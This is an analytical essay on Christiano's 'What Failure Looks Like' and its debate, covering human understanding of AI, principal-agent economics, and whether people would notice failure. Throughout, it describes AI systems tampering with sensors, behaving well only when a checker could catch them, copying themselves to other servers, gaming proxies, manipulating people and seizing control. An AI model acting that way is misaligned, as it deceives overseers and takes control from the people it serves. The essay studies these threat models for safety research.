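In the most interesting case, people lose causal and system understanding but can still tell, and agree, whether results are good. They see the city becoming more dangerous. They can't explain why or design a good measure, but they can try several repairs, drop the ones that fail, and keep whichever one really makes the city safer, or they can return to an older arrangement. The "genuine ambiguity" that Christiano expects among intellectual elites would mostly disappear.

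People could still lose control in this case, but the cause would have to be something other than confusion. Their judgement might be too slow, for example if each repair took five years to assess and the economy changed completely in two. Or AI systems might prevent the repairs. In his AXRP interview, Christiano compared these systems to 100 billion employees to whom people have delegated all the work, and said that once they exist "the ship has sailed". People could then understand everything that was happening but still be unable to change much. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes another way people could lose control while seeing it happen. Machines replace people in almost every role, and economies and states stop serving human interests because they no longer need human participation.

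So none of the three losses is strictly necessary for people to lose their influence over the future. But the whimper is the more specific claim that people lose control without ever agreeing that things have gone wrong, and without any AI system having to want power for its own sake. That claim depends most on the loss of outcome judgement, especially shared outcome judgement. Christiano places the turning point where repairs become too complex for human reasoning, which is a loss of system understanding. But people have often corrected institutions they didn't understand, by watching the results and changing course when they didn't like them. Complexity would stop this only if it also kept people from seeing the results, or from agreeing about them in time.

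## The first discussion, in 2019: what people would still be able to see

Soon after Christiano published his post, Dylan Matthews wrote about it for the news site Vox. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, quoted the article in a comment on the post. Matthews had written that Part I doesn't quite envision human extinction but "envisions human irrelevance, as we become agents of machines we created".

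Shulman blamed this reading more on the post than on the article, because he thought Christiano's wording systematically misled readers into picturing a future without robot armies. He argued that any army worth having would be robotic by that stage. AI systems with the wrong goals would therefore control the world's military force, and could take everything from humanity even if humanity united against them.

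Christiano agreed in part. Matthews had taken "influence" in Part II to mean social influence, like that of a founder over investors. Christiano admitted that the word was misleading, since control of the military was one of his central examples of influence. He also accepted that he had miscommunicated the end state, and that the post's phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. But he didn't want to focus on robot armies. He expected failure to come soon after it became possible, which would be before machines could beat a united humanity in open war. He thought that talking about such a war makes unity look like a solution when it only delays failure. Shulman replied that AI ends up controlling the means of force either way, and that readers need to know how the process ends as well as how it starts.

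Christiano went further in Shulman's direction in a later remark, which a commenter called Mau copied into the thread. He counted the catastrophic versions of Part I as a kind of "misaligned power-seeking" and said that this is the main way the problem becomes irreversible. People could still drift into the failure without any AI system seeking power. But on this view the drift usually becomes permanent because AI systems hold on to power, and by then nobody could miss it, so the important question for Part I is what people can see before that point.

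### Scenes that still look fine

Christiano answered that people would see nothing terrible. He placed robot armies in Part II. In Part I, the only problem is specifying goals, and he thought developers could probably build systems that really avoid killing people. He wrote that one straightforward method is to have an AI system do things "that are predicted to lead to videos that people rate as acceptable".

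Such a system might consider many plans, predict what cameras would record if it carried out each one, estimate how people would rate the footage, and discard any plan with a bad rating. It would discard a plan in which robots shoot people, for example. This doesn't require anyone to define a good society, because people only have to recognize a terrible scene.

Christiano then made his central claim, that the videos still look fine when things have gone badly wrong. The deep problem lies in facts too complicated for humans to understand, and asking whether the robots are killing people won't reveal it.

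He gave no example of such a fact, so here is an invented one. The residents of a town own shares in AI-run companies that supply almost everything they need. Cameras show full shops, safe streets and a lively council meeting, and all the footage is genuine. Over several years, the companies have rewritten thousands of contracts with one another. Each change was harmless by itself, but together they mean that shareholder votes no longer alter what any company does. A resident who watched all the footage would learn nothing about the contracts, and a lawyer who read the contracts couldn't work out their joint effect. The residents might discover the problem only when they voted for something that the companies' systems opposed.

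The residents still have outcome judgement about the shops and the streets, but not about their own control over the companies, because nobody has the system understanding needed to see that this control is gone. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano later gave reasons to expect more facts that people cannot judge. AI systems will have seen far more data about their field than any person has, and they will think very quickly.

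This version of the story doesn't fit everything in the original post. Part I's late failures include extortion, theft and police coercion, which would look bad on video. Christiano's reply to Shulman suggests a way to reconcile them. He said he was imagining the most probable cases in which people fail, not a world where nobody tries to make AI safe. People in those cases would have trained away the crudest abuses. That makes the story more believable but removes the harms that are easiest to point to. The remaining harm is mostly a loss of control, which people may not notice until they try to exercise that control.

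*What Failure Looks Like: Distilling the Discussion* (Ben Pace, 2020), a summary of Christiano's post and its comments, described the harms more concretely. In Pace's version, economic output, reported happiness and approval of Congress all rise while crime continues and people's lives are miserable. People believe that things are going well because they can no longer check the figures independently. Pace warned that he had probably made most of his errors where he stressed concrete details more than the original did, and this may be one of them. Miserable people generally know that they are miserable, even when the national figures are good, and Christiano wrote that people really will be getting richer for a while. The objection that people would notice is therefore much stronger against Pace's version than against Christiano's.

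Christiano had another reason to insist on scenes that look fine. He thought much of the discussion about AI safety was about how to give an AI system an objective that keeps it from killing everyone. He didn't consider this the important or interesting part of choosing an objective, and he thought it made people optimistic about obviously inadequate solutions. The rated videos, for example, would provide an objective that keeps the AI from killing everyone, but the town would still lose control of its companies.

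### Whether a good picture needs a good world

Shulman replied by quoting an earlier text by Christiano. It described an "unaligned benchmark", a design for a powerful but possibly unsafe AI system against which researchers could compare safer ones. In the quoted passage, one model predicts what the system's sensors will record after each action. People score sequences of actions and predicted recordings. A second model learns to predict those scores, and the system favours sequences with high predicted scores. This closely resembles the arrangement with the rated videos.

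Christiano was far less reassuring in that text. He was "quite confident" that a world that looks appealing on screen is not the same as a good world. He thought the gap was already large and would grow much larger. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a similar gap in the work of present-day AI systems. A system can earn a high score by improving the world or by controlling what reaches the sensors, and controlling the sensors involves far fewer constraints. A police system needs officers, evidence and residents' cooperation to reduce burglaries, but it only needs access to the camera to produce footage of a quiet street. Making the instruments report a good result without achieving it is called sensor tampering.

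People who understood all the system's actions in detail could pick out those that might corrupt a sensor. But Christiano thought this would become "totally intractable" once the system made complicated plans. Even a system with human-level ability could secretly work with an outside attacker who corrupts the sensor, or put a copy of itself on another server to help. People would lose causal understanding first, because they could no longer tell what an action was for. They would then have to rely on outcome judgement, which the system could corrupt by controlling the recordings.

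In the town with the contracts, the footage was true but left out what mattered, so a resident who went to look at the streets would find them as safe as they appeared on screen. Tampered footage, by contrast, is false, and someone who walks down the street may find the broken windows. To keep up the deception, a system would also have to control that person's access to the street or their report.

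Shulman asked Christiano what had changed. Was he now very confident that no AI company would build such a system? Did he mean only that the tampering would come shortly before the robot armies? Or did he expect AI systems to develop goals about the outside world, such as real corporate profits, which a faked camera feed wouldn't help them achieve? Christiano didn't address the third possibility. It matters because a system whose goal is high ratings has a reason to tamper with the camera, while one whose goal is real profits would do so only if it helped the business.

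On the first, Christiano said that his story required only that people have access to some well-behaved AI that could help defend them against the rest, not that every AI company behave well. He also said that he had described the benchmark's behavior to illustrate the problem, not as a forecast. He thought success more likely than failure, and a few months later Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, presented him as relatively hopeful about advanced AI. He reasoned that if success is likely, the most realistic failures are near misses, in which people have already solved the easier problems. Someone who expects things to go badly will instead picture complete failures, and he suspected that this explained part of his disagreement with Shulman.

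He considered overt sensor tampering one of the easier problems. He argued that most plausible routes to it pass through intermediate stages that leave hints of corruption, which a weaker AI system could recognize. The tampering would then earn a low reward, and training would steer the stronger system away from it.

Some invented numbers show how this could work and where it might stop working. Suppose that a successful faked recording earns a system 10 points more than honest work, and that a failed attempt costs it 100 points when the weaker system notices:

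| Chance that the weaker system notices | Average gain from tampering |
|---|---|
| 50% | −45 points |
| 9.1% | 0 points |
| 5% | +4.5 points |

A clumsy system that the checker catches half the time learns not to tamper with the cameras. Once a system can escape notice more than about 91% of the time, tampering earns more reward on average than leaving the cameras alone. By then, the system may have learned never to touch the cameras, in which case it might not discover that tampering now earns more. Or it may have learned to leave them alone only when a checker could catch it. Both rules earn the same reward in early training, so people can't tell from the record of rewards which one the system has learned.

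Christiano conceded that the protection would eventually break down. He thought this would happen "quite late", but didn't argue for that timing in the thread. His argument about hints is plausible for a system that improves gradually under constant checking, but weaker for one that people train in private and release when it is already very capable. Sensors play a much larger part in his second failure story, from 2021.

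### How little time people might have

In this same exchange, Christiano conceded that Part I misleads readers about its pace. He told Shulman that a robot takeover would follow "shortly later", perhaps after about a year, depending on how early things went wrong.

He also said that people might avoid sensor tampering and killing for a long "subjective time". He didn't define the phrase, but he seems to have meant time measured by how much happens in it. If the economy changed twenty times as fast as it does today, one calendar year would bring twenty years' worth of change. A government that surveyed households every year would then be as badly informed as one that surveys them every twenty years today.

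A short period makes it harder for people to discover that something has gone wrong and respond in time. Residents can't look back over ten years of decline if the whole decline takes one year, and most elections, court cases and academic studies would finish too late. But fast change is also easier to notice than slow change. People who might get used to a city deteriorating over a generation would probably be alarmed if the same thing happened within months.

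Christiano still had reasons to write about the early part of the process. He thought a sensible reader would find a story about killer robots hard to believe, and would rightly blame the earlier moment when people lost control. He also wanted to describe the part that was reasonably accurate whatever one thought about a coming explosion in technological growth.

### Would people use AI to see better?

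Christiano's defence against tampering requires AI systems that people can trust to catch other systems. Shulman thought that people with such systems would also immediately use fairly aligned AI to make better aligned AI, and would largely reverse harms such as the manipulation that results when Facebook maximizes clicks. If people had already lost the power to reverse such harms, he thought they would go on to lose nearly all control. He therefore considered the states in between unstable and expected the world to end up at one extreme or the other.

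His argument assumes that people can still judge outcomes well enough to know that something needs reversing, and that AI provides the understanding of the system needed to reverse it. But he allowed for a mixed world where, for example, AI systems might take over the United States and China while Japan's AI assistants and robot army stayed under human control, and both kinds of state might last.

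A commenter called SoerenMind agreed about the extremes but doubted that people would reach the good one so easily. A somewhat aligned system may aim at the wrong thing when people ask it to solve alignment, as it may elsewhere. The plan works best if the system produces solutions that people can check, but if people could check them, supervising AI would already be fairly easy. SoerenMind saw one other route, in which people use a somewhat aligned system that is a little smarter than them to help build the next, and so on. This requires alignment to improve along with intelligence at every step, which SoerenMind called plausible but "a big assumption".

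Rohin Shah was more optimistic, and "somewhat" expected even Part I to be solved by default. He thought the story seemed to assume that human reasoning would stay as powerful as it is today, whereas people could use increasingly capable AI to improve it. Christiano had been promoting this approach himself, and Shah thought people with powerful AI would naturally try it. Shah's comment mainly concerns causal and system understanding. For example, an AI assistant might explain why a police reform should work, or trace what the companies' contracts do together.

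Shah's description of the premise isn't quite right, since Part I only requires human reasoning to fall behind its competitors. Also, if developers train the assistant on whether users feel that they understand, it may learn to produce that feeling even when they don't. Shah's remedy works best where people can check the help independently, as with a mathematical proof or a forecast for next month, and is least reliable for questions like whether a town still controls its companies.

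Wei Dai's list of missing disasters included "AI-powered memetic warfare", in which AI systems spread ideas so effective at taking hold of people's minds that everyone becomes "effectively insane". Christiano considered this a separate problem from intent alignment. Wei Dai replied that it looked like an extreme case of getting what you measure, with persuasion as the thing measured.

Either of them could be right, depending on how it happens. If a propagandist asks for a campaign that drives the other side mad and an AI system delivers it, the system has done what its user wanted, so this isn't an alignment failure. If a company asks for a news service that keeps readers satisfied, and the service gradually makes them unable to think clearly, nobody wanted that result and it belongs to Part I. In both cases people lose outcome judgement first. If they became truly insane, they would also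 lose the other two kinds of understanding and couldn't follow the explanations that Shah's assistants offered.

Vanessa Kosoy replied to the exchange about robot armies that she could easily imagine an AI takeover that works mostly through manipulation, with the physical elimination of people as an afterthought. It might even look like everyone agreeing to euthanasia, possibly without understanding what they had agreed to. This would be as deadly as the ending Shulman described, but the victims might not recognize it as an attack.

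Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether the post described the future or a gradual collapse that was already under way. He thought that existing machine learning systems were making the problems of Part I much worse, and that civilization had little ability left to achieve anything that a short-term feedback loop can't measure. Even on LessWrong, he wrote, appeals to concerns that people couldn't measure or make explicit were "a near-impossible sell". This is mainly a complaint about causal understanding. Someone may have good reasons to expect a policy to turn out badly, but other people will disregard them if they don't include a number. Mowshowitz had evidently kept his own outcome judgement, or at least believed that he had, but he thought society wouldn't act on it.

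He gave an impression without measurements, so his comment is weak evidence that the collapse has begun. Other commenters found the same resemblance to the present more reassuring. Donald Hobson expected AI systems of this kind to be no worse aligned than modern capitalism, and Tobias Baumann asked why AI should worsen a problem that human organizations have always had. Mowshowitz ended by asking what to do next if the failure has already happened. Only John Maxwell answered him directly, and he suggested getting a job at a company that controls an important algorithm.

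## The objection from the economics of hired agents, 2019 to 2020

Several commenters on the 2019 post doubted that AI systems would serve people much worse than companies and governments already do. The economist Robin Hanson gave this doubt a firmer basis in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). Economists have long studied what happens when one party, the principal, hires another, the agent, and can't see everything the agent knows and does. Shareholders, for example, depend on a chief executive in this way. Hanson thought Christiano was describing the same kind of relationship, but with far worse results than this research gives any reason to expect.

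### What an agent gains from not being watched

Economists call this difficulty the principal-agent problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes its account of the costs from a 1976 paper by Jensen and Meckling. The principal spends money on monitoring, the agent spends money on giving assurances, and some value is still lost because the agent doesn't do quite what the principal would have chosen. The agent may also earn more than it would take to get the job done, a surplus called an agency rent.

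Suppose a shop makes $100,000 in a good year and nothing in a bad one. The owner can't run it herself, so it stays closed without a manager. The chance of a good year is 80% if the manager works carefully and 40% if he doesn't. He would work carefully for $10,000. If the owner could watch him, she would pay him that and keep $70,000 on average.

She can't watch him, so she offers a bonus for a good year. Careful work costs him $10,000 and raises his chance of getting the bonus by 40 percentage points, so the bonus has to be $25,000 to make careful work worth it to him. He earns $20,000 on average for work he would have done for $10,000, and the extra $10,000 is his agency rent. She keeps $60,000.

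Poor monitoring alone doesn't produce this rent. The rent would disappear if the manager had savings and could pay $10,000 for the job in advance, or if equally good candidates could bid for it.

### Hanson's argument

If the shop were twice as big and every sum of money doubled, the manager's rent would be $20,000 and the owner's share $120,000. Hanson found it plausible that AI systems would follow this pattern as they become more capable. People would get more from them, the systems would gain more too, and more would be lost compared with a perfect arrangement. He read Christiano as claiming that the losses would grow so much faster than the benefits that people would end up catastrophically worse off. He knew of nothing in the research to support that.

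According to Hanson, economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage. Agents are harder to manage when they hide more of what they know and do, when results are noisy, and when principals and agents are impatient or averse to risk. They are also harder to manage when they are difficult to replace or can easily coordinate, and when principals can threaten more extreme outcomes. But economists have "not found that smarter agents are more problematic, all else equal", he wrote. Their models usually assume agents who reason perfectly, and the rents in those models are modest.

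Hanson asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage the kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse by choosing a more capable adviser, or if all the available advisers became more capable. He suspected the child would do better. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) supports part of this view. Handing decisions to a very capable agent with somewhat different aims can be rational if its abilities open up better opportunities.

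Hanson therefore denies that a growing gap in understanding harms the side that understands less. The child has little causal or system understanding and may never gain more, but could still benefit from every improvement in the advisers. If Hanson is right, the understanding step could be true and people could still be fine.

The words "all else equal" are important because several items on Hanson's list would change in Part I. People would see less of what the systems do and find the results harder to interpret. But AI systems are easy to copy, so they should be easier to replace than a gifted minister. Hanson added in the comments that only some hidden information causes trouble, such as information about an agent's ability and effort, and that he saw no reason for smarter agents to have much more of it.

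### Richer, but with less influence

Christiano replied that economists' models also assume a perfectly rational principal. He expected a principal who reasons less well than the agent to face losses like those from hidden information, since failing to work something out is much like not being told it. Hanson answered that some models pair a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent, and that the agent doesn't earn huge extra rents in them. He asked for a concrete model in which it did.

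Christiano also changed the story about the child so that the child is worse off when the king next door gets much smarter advisers. As the rivalry between the kingdoms becomes too complicated for a child to follow, the child has to defer more and more to their own advisers to keep up. This is a better picture of Part I than Hanson's, but it depends heavily on competition, because a child with no rivals could dismiss any adviser who became too hard to understand.

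In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined what the economic research implies for AI risk and asked Christiano whether his story required very high agency rents. He said it did not. In his view, ordinary rents make AI systems collectively richer, and people are also better off in absolute terms unless there is a conflict, much as a rising China makes Americans better off. But people's share of influence over the future falls, and they care about that as well as their wealth.

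Some invented figures show how far the two can diverge. People start with 100 units of wealth, which grows by 5% a year. AI systems have gained one unit through agency rents, and they reinvest everything, so their wealth grows by 20% a year:

| | Start | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's wealth | 100 | 265 | 704 |
| AI systems' wealth | 1 | 38 | 1,470 |
| People's share of the total | 99% | 87% | 32% |

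After 40 years, people are seven times as rich but hold less than a third of the wealth, even though the original rent was tiny. This requires AI systems to be able to keep their gains and invest them for themselves. Hanson and Christiano agreed that without agency rents, the wealth AI produces would go to the people who own the systems. Carlier and Davidson therefore thought that AI systems probably wouldn't gain much influence if they could earn almost no rents. They added that some systems are switched off after each use, which would make it hard for them to save anything.

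Nobody in this exchange knew how large the rents would be. They tend to be larger when tasks are complex and hard to monitor, but a principal who can choose among many nearly identical AI systems can pick the one that demands the least. Wei Dai questioned whether poor monitoring would produce any rents at all once agents compete. In response, Carlier and Davidson changed their claim that AI agents would get some rents to say only that they might.

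Christiano's reply defends the ending of Part I, where people lose their influence, better than it defends the harms that come before it. Those harms, such as police hiding crime and companies living by extortion, make people worse off in absolute terms. Hanson objected that the fear of machines growing relatively rich is an old one, while Part I seemed to be about AI systems that appear to help people but don't. Carlier and Davidson thought the post's wording made Hanson's reading reasonable.

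### Rulers deposed by their advisers

Stuart Armstrong, another AI risk researcher, replied to Hanson that agents betray their principals completely when they can get away with it, and he gave examples from political history. Richard III was supposed to protect the young Edward V of England, but deposed him and probably had him killed. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. In Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the chief administrator took the throne from the ten-year-old king Athitayawong 36 days into his reign. Armstrong thought economists see limited losses because they mostly study places where courts and rivals punish the worst behavior, and that nobody can count on institutions to restrain very capable AI.

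A commenter pointed out that Armstrong's list of deposed child rulers suffers from selection bias. The list shows that delegation can go disastrously wrong, but to show that a wider gap in ability makes disaster more likely, Armstrong would need to know whether advisers depose child rulers more often than adult ones. Hanson made much the same reply. Another commenter suggested that more capable agents might make the successes better and the failures worse, which would increase the risk of catastrophe even if the average result improved.

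Armstrong's cases fit Part II better than Part I. These rulers fell to people who could seize power by other means, and an adult who understood the plot might have fallen too. But his point about institutions applies to both parts. Carlier and Davidson were less worried about it. They thought people could enforce agreements while AI systems were about as smart as humans, or with the help of powerful AI. They also expected people to soon stop using systems they couldn't hold to an agreement. This assumes that people would notice, which is a separate objection with a longer history.

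### What the owner doesn't know

In the shop example, the owner can't lose by hiring a manager. She knows what he can do and how likely each result is, so if no contract would benefit her, she keeps the shop closed. Rohin Shah argued in reply to Hanson that a model with a rational principal can't show delegation making her worse off, because she would have refused to delegate.

Carlier and Davidson searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent and found only two papers. Economists they consulted said the field's questions rarely call for such models. Economists who study limited reasoning usually look at firms that exploit the mistakes of their customers or workers, and there the firm is the principal. The results also depend on detailed assumptions about the task, which economists add because they can say little in general about the best contract. A finding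 about salespeople may therefore not hold for chief executives, let alone for AI systems far more intelligent than their owners.

A few models do include a principal who is unaware of something the agent can do. Suppose the shop's manager can guarantee a good year by skipping repairs, which takes him no effort but causes $200,000 of damage later. The owner doesn't know this is possible and offers the usual $25,000 bonus, so the manager skips the repairs and collects it. The owner receives $100,000, pays the bonus and suffers the damage, which leaves her $125,000 worse off than if she had never opened the shop.

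The microeconomist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that economists may pay such conclusions little attention because they follow so directly from the assumptions. He warned against reading the research as proof that incentives can't produce perverse results. Carlier and Davidson concluded that these models wouldn't help much with the older story of a sudden AI takeover, because the main uncertainty is whether people will fail to foresee a catastrophic action, and the modeller has to decide that in advance.

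Hanson disagreed, replying that ordinary working relationships contain plenty of unawareness and that simple models such as supply and demand are useful even though their conclusions follow easily. If unawareness matters so much for AI, he said, the people who worry about it should build the models. He also said he had claimed that the burden of argument lay with those who thought AI was radically different, not that the research was strong evidence against high rents.

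The same limitation applies to Part I. The principal understands what the agent can do in the usual models, but not in the unawareness models. The understanding step is a claim about how people get from the first condition to the second. Neither kind of model covers that change, so the economics neither refutes nor supports the step. But the shop example does show why outcome judgement matters afterwards. If the owner traces the damage to the missed repairs, she loses money once, but if she blames the weather, she may give the manager another bonus next year.

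Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance who had thought Hanson's critique worth exploring in more detail, said that Carlier and Davidson had "pretty persuaded" him, though he still saw more to think through. He had a separate doubt about Part I, because societies have relied on more proxies and optimized them harder since the industrial revolution, and life has kept improving. This is good evidence that heavy use of proxies isn't harmful in itself, but weaker evidence about the understanding step, because people could still repair the proxies that failed then.

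### Models of people who can't evaluate AI

Economists and computer scientists have since built some of the models that Hanson asked for. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a person who cares about several features of the world and gives an AI system a goal that mentions only some of them. The features compete for limited resources, so the system keeps improving the ones in its goal at the expense of the rest. Under certain conditions, the person ends up worse off than at the start by an arbitrarily large amount. One of these conditions is that the neglected features can fall far enough.

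In that model the person never changes the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that someone who revises the goal at regular intervals, based on how the system is using resources, can gain even if the system behaves as badly as the current goal allows. The outcome therefore depends on whether people can keep repairing their proxies.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also assumes a fixed goal, and it attributes the danger to the agent's capability. A coding agent that acted at random could do little damage to a power grid, because engineers would reject its changes. Only a competent agent could leave the grid's operators worse off than without it. This contradicts Hanson's view of smarter agents, but again only when people can't correct the goal.

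Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a more general result that is much easier for Hanson to accept. If people can evaluate only some aspects of an AI system's work, and the system responds to their evaluation, it puts too little effort into the others. Suppose that a system has 100 units of effort to divide between a task that people check and an equally important one that they don't, and that each is worth the square root of the effort spent on it. The best division is 50 units each. A system that gives equal weight to its score and to what people want will spend 80 on the checked task and 20 on the other:

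| Units of effort | Value with the best division | Value people get | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.1 | 13.4 | 0.7 |
| 400 | 28.3 | 26.8 | 1.5 |

When the system's capacity quadruples, the loss and the benefit both double, which is consistent with Hanson's scaling argument. People never get the best possible result, but they are always better off with the more capable system.

Wang and Huang conjecture that this pattern eventually breaks down. Beyond some level of capability, a system may gain more by making its work harder to evaluate than by doing it better, and further progress could then leave people worse off. This "capability trap" is the closest formal counterpart to what Hanson denied. They offer only a partial argument for it, and they assume that as a system becomes more capable, the share of its work that evaluation covers stays the same or falls. That assumption is close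 to the understanding step.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models a different kind of ignorance, in which people misjudge how well an AI system is aligned with them. They delegate to it in cases where a well-informed person never would. Some would do better with a default choice, made without thinking the problem through. If the bias in the model is one half, the expected loss for people on the borderline is about four times what it would be with the default.

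In other recent models, the principal still has better information than the agent. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the principal knows how the environment works and the agent is mistaken about it. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) assumes that a customer knows in advance how the quality scores of the available AI models are distributed.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, begin from the opposite assumption. They argue that AI is making work cheap to automate much faster than people can learn to verify it. A firm may then profit from deploying systems it can't check, because it keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk. They expect a growing amount of "counterfeit utility", output that scores well but doesn't serve what people wanted. Their argument is close to Part I, and it explains why a firm might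 keep using these systems even if it knew it couldn't evaluate the results.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, shows how harm to others can outweigh market restraint. The AI agents in his model pursue a mix of their firm's profit and a proxy score, and they divert computing capacity to the score. As they divert more, the remaining useful work becomes more valuable, which discourages further diversion. But total diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm, and each owner ignores their own contribution to that risk. Owners in his one-sector economy can therefore install more AI than is good for people as a whole, although an example with two sectors shows the reverse. Pinter asked AI models for plausible numbers, and their central estimates imply little diversion. These estimates are weak evidence about the size of the effect, but the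 mechanism doesn't depend on them. The owners in this model know what their AI agents are aiming for, so people could suffer this kind of harm without any loss of understanding.

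## The objection that people would notice, 2019 to 2022

Part I allows for a period in which people recognize bad proxies and repair them. The detection objection holds that this period need never end, because people will notice if an AI system makes their lives worse, complain and force a change, as they have with earlier technologies. Donald Hobson, in a comment on the 2019 post, gives a reason to expect plenty of warning from AI systems that learn by trial and error. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a LessWrong post from the end of 2019, argues from the history of computing.

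### Dantzig's diet

In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way to find the best solution to a large class of planning problems. Dantzig (1990) recalls that the work grew out of a chance to mechanize the air force's planning. One early test was to find the cheapest diet that would meet a person's nutritional needs. The economist George Stigler's earlier educated guess cost only 24 cents a year more than the true minimum, according to Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025).

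In the early 1950s a doctor told Dantzig to lose weight, and he decided to let a computer plan his meals. He wanted the diet that would make him feel fullest on fewer than 1,500 calories a day. He had no direct measure of fullness, so he used the weight of the food without its water as a proxy. He told his wife to serve whatever the machine prescribed. It prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar, because his data listed vinegar as containing no water. He removed vinegar from the list, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds, he settled for a common-sense diet.

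According to *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, people who get a powerful new method normally try it on everything, quickly notice where it gives bad answers, and stop using it there. Someone in 1950 might have worried that computers would make people forget love, honour and justice, which nobody can compute. People have since used computers mostly for problems they wanted to solve anyway, and they still care about things that can't be computed.

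But Dantzig's case was easy because he could judge the result by reading the menu, without knowing how the algorithm had arrived at it. Suppose the computer had found a tasty, filling diet that damaged his kidneys over twenty years. Neither reading the menu nor eating from it for a month would have warned him.

The post raises two more objections, though its author considered none of the three decisive. One is that a gradual failure should become visible gradually, yet the author saw no particular sign of Part I by the end of 2019, when machine learning was already in wide use. The other is that Christiano may have picked the wrong dividing line, since machine learning also struggles where data are scarce. A country's GDP is easy to look up, but there are at most a few hundred readings of it, too few to train a deep learning system. One could therefore tell a similar story in which AI transforms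 microeconomics and leaves macroeconomics behind, and the author asked why ease of measurement deserves special attention.

### Why trial and error gives warning

Hobson pictured AI systems a little better than those of 2019. People would check a system and then put it in charge of something, such as a city's traffic lights. That system might learn to send drivers in circles, because moving cars don't count as part of a traffic jam. It wouldn't hack into the next city's lights, because its designers gave it no such option.

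Suppose that nobody told this system that crashes are bad, and that the city scores it partly on public opinion. Hobson argued that the system would have to cause several crashes that were clearly its own fault before it learned to cause only those that people blame on someone else. By then, the city would probably have switched it off or rebuilt it. He thought that only a small and complicated part of the ways to do harm are ones a system can get away with, so a system that learns by trial and error will usually find the obvious ways first.

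This argument relies on the fact that the AI systems in Part I don't have to want to deceive anyone. Unlike a system that plans its deception in secret, they have no reason to behave well until they have found a safe trick. They learn from their mistakes, so they would have to make some that people could notice. Other cities would also run different systems with different faults, and each city could learn from the others. Hobson expected people to remain the best at abstract reasoning about new situations, and to keep the power to switch the systems off.

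Hobson's argument is weaker if a system can test its plans in simulation, where people may not see the failures. Christiano included this possibility in Part I, where someone who wants Bob's vote can build a model of Bob and use it to search for actions that will win the vote. A traffic system with a good model of public opinion could predict which crashes people would blame on it and rule those out before changing any lights. Hobson counted simulated failures as another source of warning, but they are useful as warnings only if somebody examines them, and a system may discard millions of bad plans that no person sees. He also conceded that a vastly more capable AI could make the whole process irrelevant at any time.

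### Shah's reply, and the difference between advice and action

Rohin Shah replied to *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* that Part I applies only when AI is responsible for a very large share of the economy, which he imagined as more than 90%. History has few precedents for that, and AI had very little economic impact at the time, so the absence of evidence wasn't surprising.

This is a fair reading of Part I, but it makes the story harder to test. If the failure appears only when AI does nearly everything, its absence when AI does 10% or 50% is not very reassuring, and people may not get good evidence until they already depend on the systems. Shah suggested one early sign, the concern about biased AI systems, since nobody can measure whether a system that classifies people is fair. But people found that bias without an agreed measure of fairness, so the example also supports the objection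 that people would notice.

On the choice of dividing line, Shah said he expected deep learning to overcome its other weaknesses in time. He found the point about scarce data somewhat convincing, but expected it to matter less as systems learned more from unlabelled data. He thought AI would probably also learn to do what people mean, not just what they measure, but he considered this the improvement least likely to happen.

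Shah also said that he pictured Part I, without a later takeover, as a world where everyone alive leads a great life but people have little control over the future and so lose more than 99% of its potential value. He mentioned this to about six people interested in AI safety, and none shared his impression. They found Part I convincing as a story about a world that is worse to live in than today's.

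The objection that people would notice is much weaker against Shah's version, as it was against the one Christiano described to Shulman. Love, honour and justice may all be flourishing, and someone could notice every change in their own life and still miss the failure.

Another commenter pointed out that Dantzig's computer only gave advice. Nobody had to drink the vinegar it recommended, so testing the method carried almost no risk. The AI systems in Part I have some autonomy, and their mistakes are subtler. Many of them learn from the results of their own actions, so they have to act before anyone knows how they will behave.

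The difference is one of degree. People sometimes follow advice automatically, as Dantzig had promised to do, and a city can have an engineer approve each change to its traffic lights. The protection comes from having somebody check the answer before it takes effect, but people automate jobs in large part to avoid paying someone to check.

### Social media as an early case

The same commenter cited Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who thought this kind of failure was already happening on social media. An algorithm that ranks posts to get the most clicks can show people what they already like. Russell argued that it can also change them so that their clicks become easier to predict, and that extremists are more predictable. He said such algorithms had "destroyed the EU, NATO and democracy". This was an exaggeration, because all three still existed,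 but researchers have since tested several of the claims behind it.

Engagement does seem to diverge from what users want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the posts that Twitter's ranking chose with the posts users would have seen in chronological order. The ranking favoured emotional posts and posts hostile to political opponents. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm picked.

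The evidence that ranking changes people is more mixed:

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Some users got a feed in order of time for three months | They spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarization didn't measurably change |
| X, 2023 | US users got either the ranked feed or a feed in order of time for seven weeks | Switching the ranking on moved some opinions in a conservative direction, and switching it off didn't move them back |
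| X, 2024 | A browser extension showed users more or less hostile partisan content for ten days | Feelings about the opposing party shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale |

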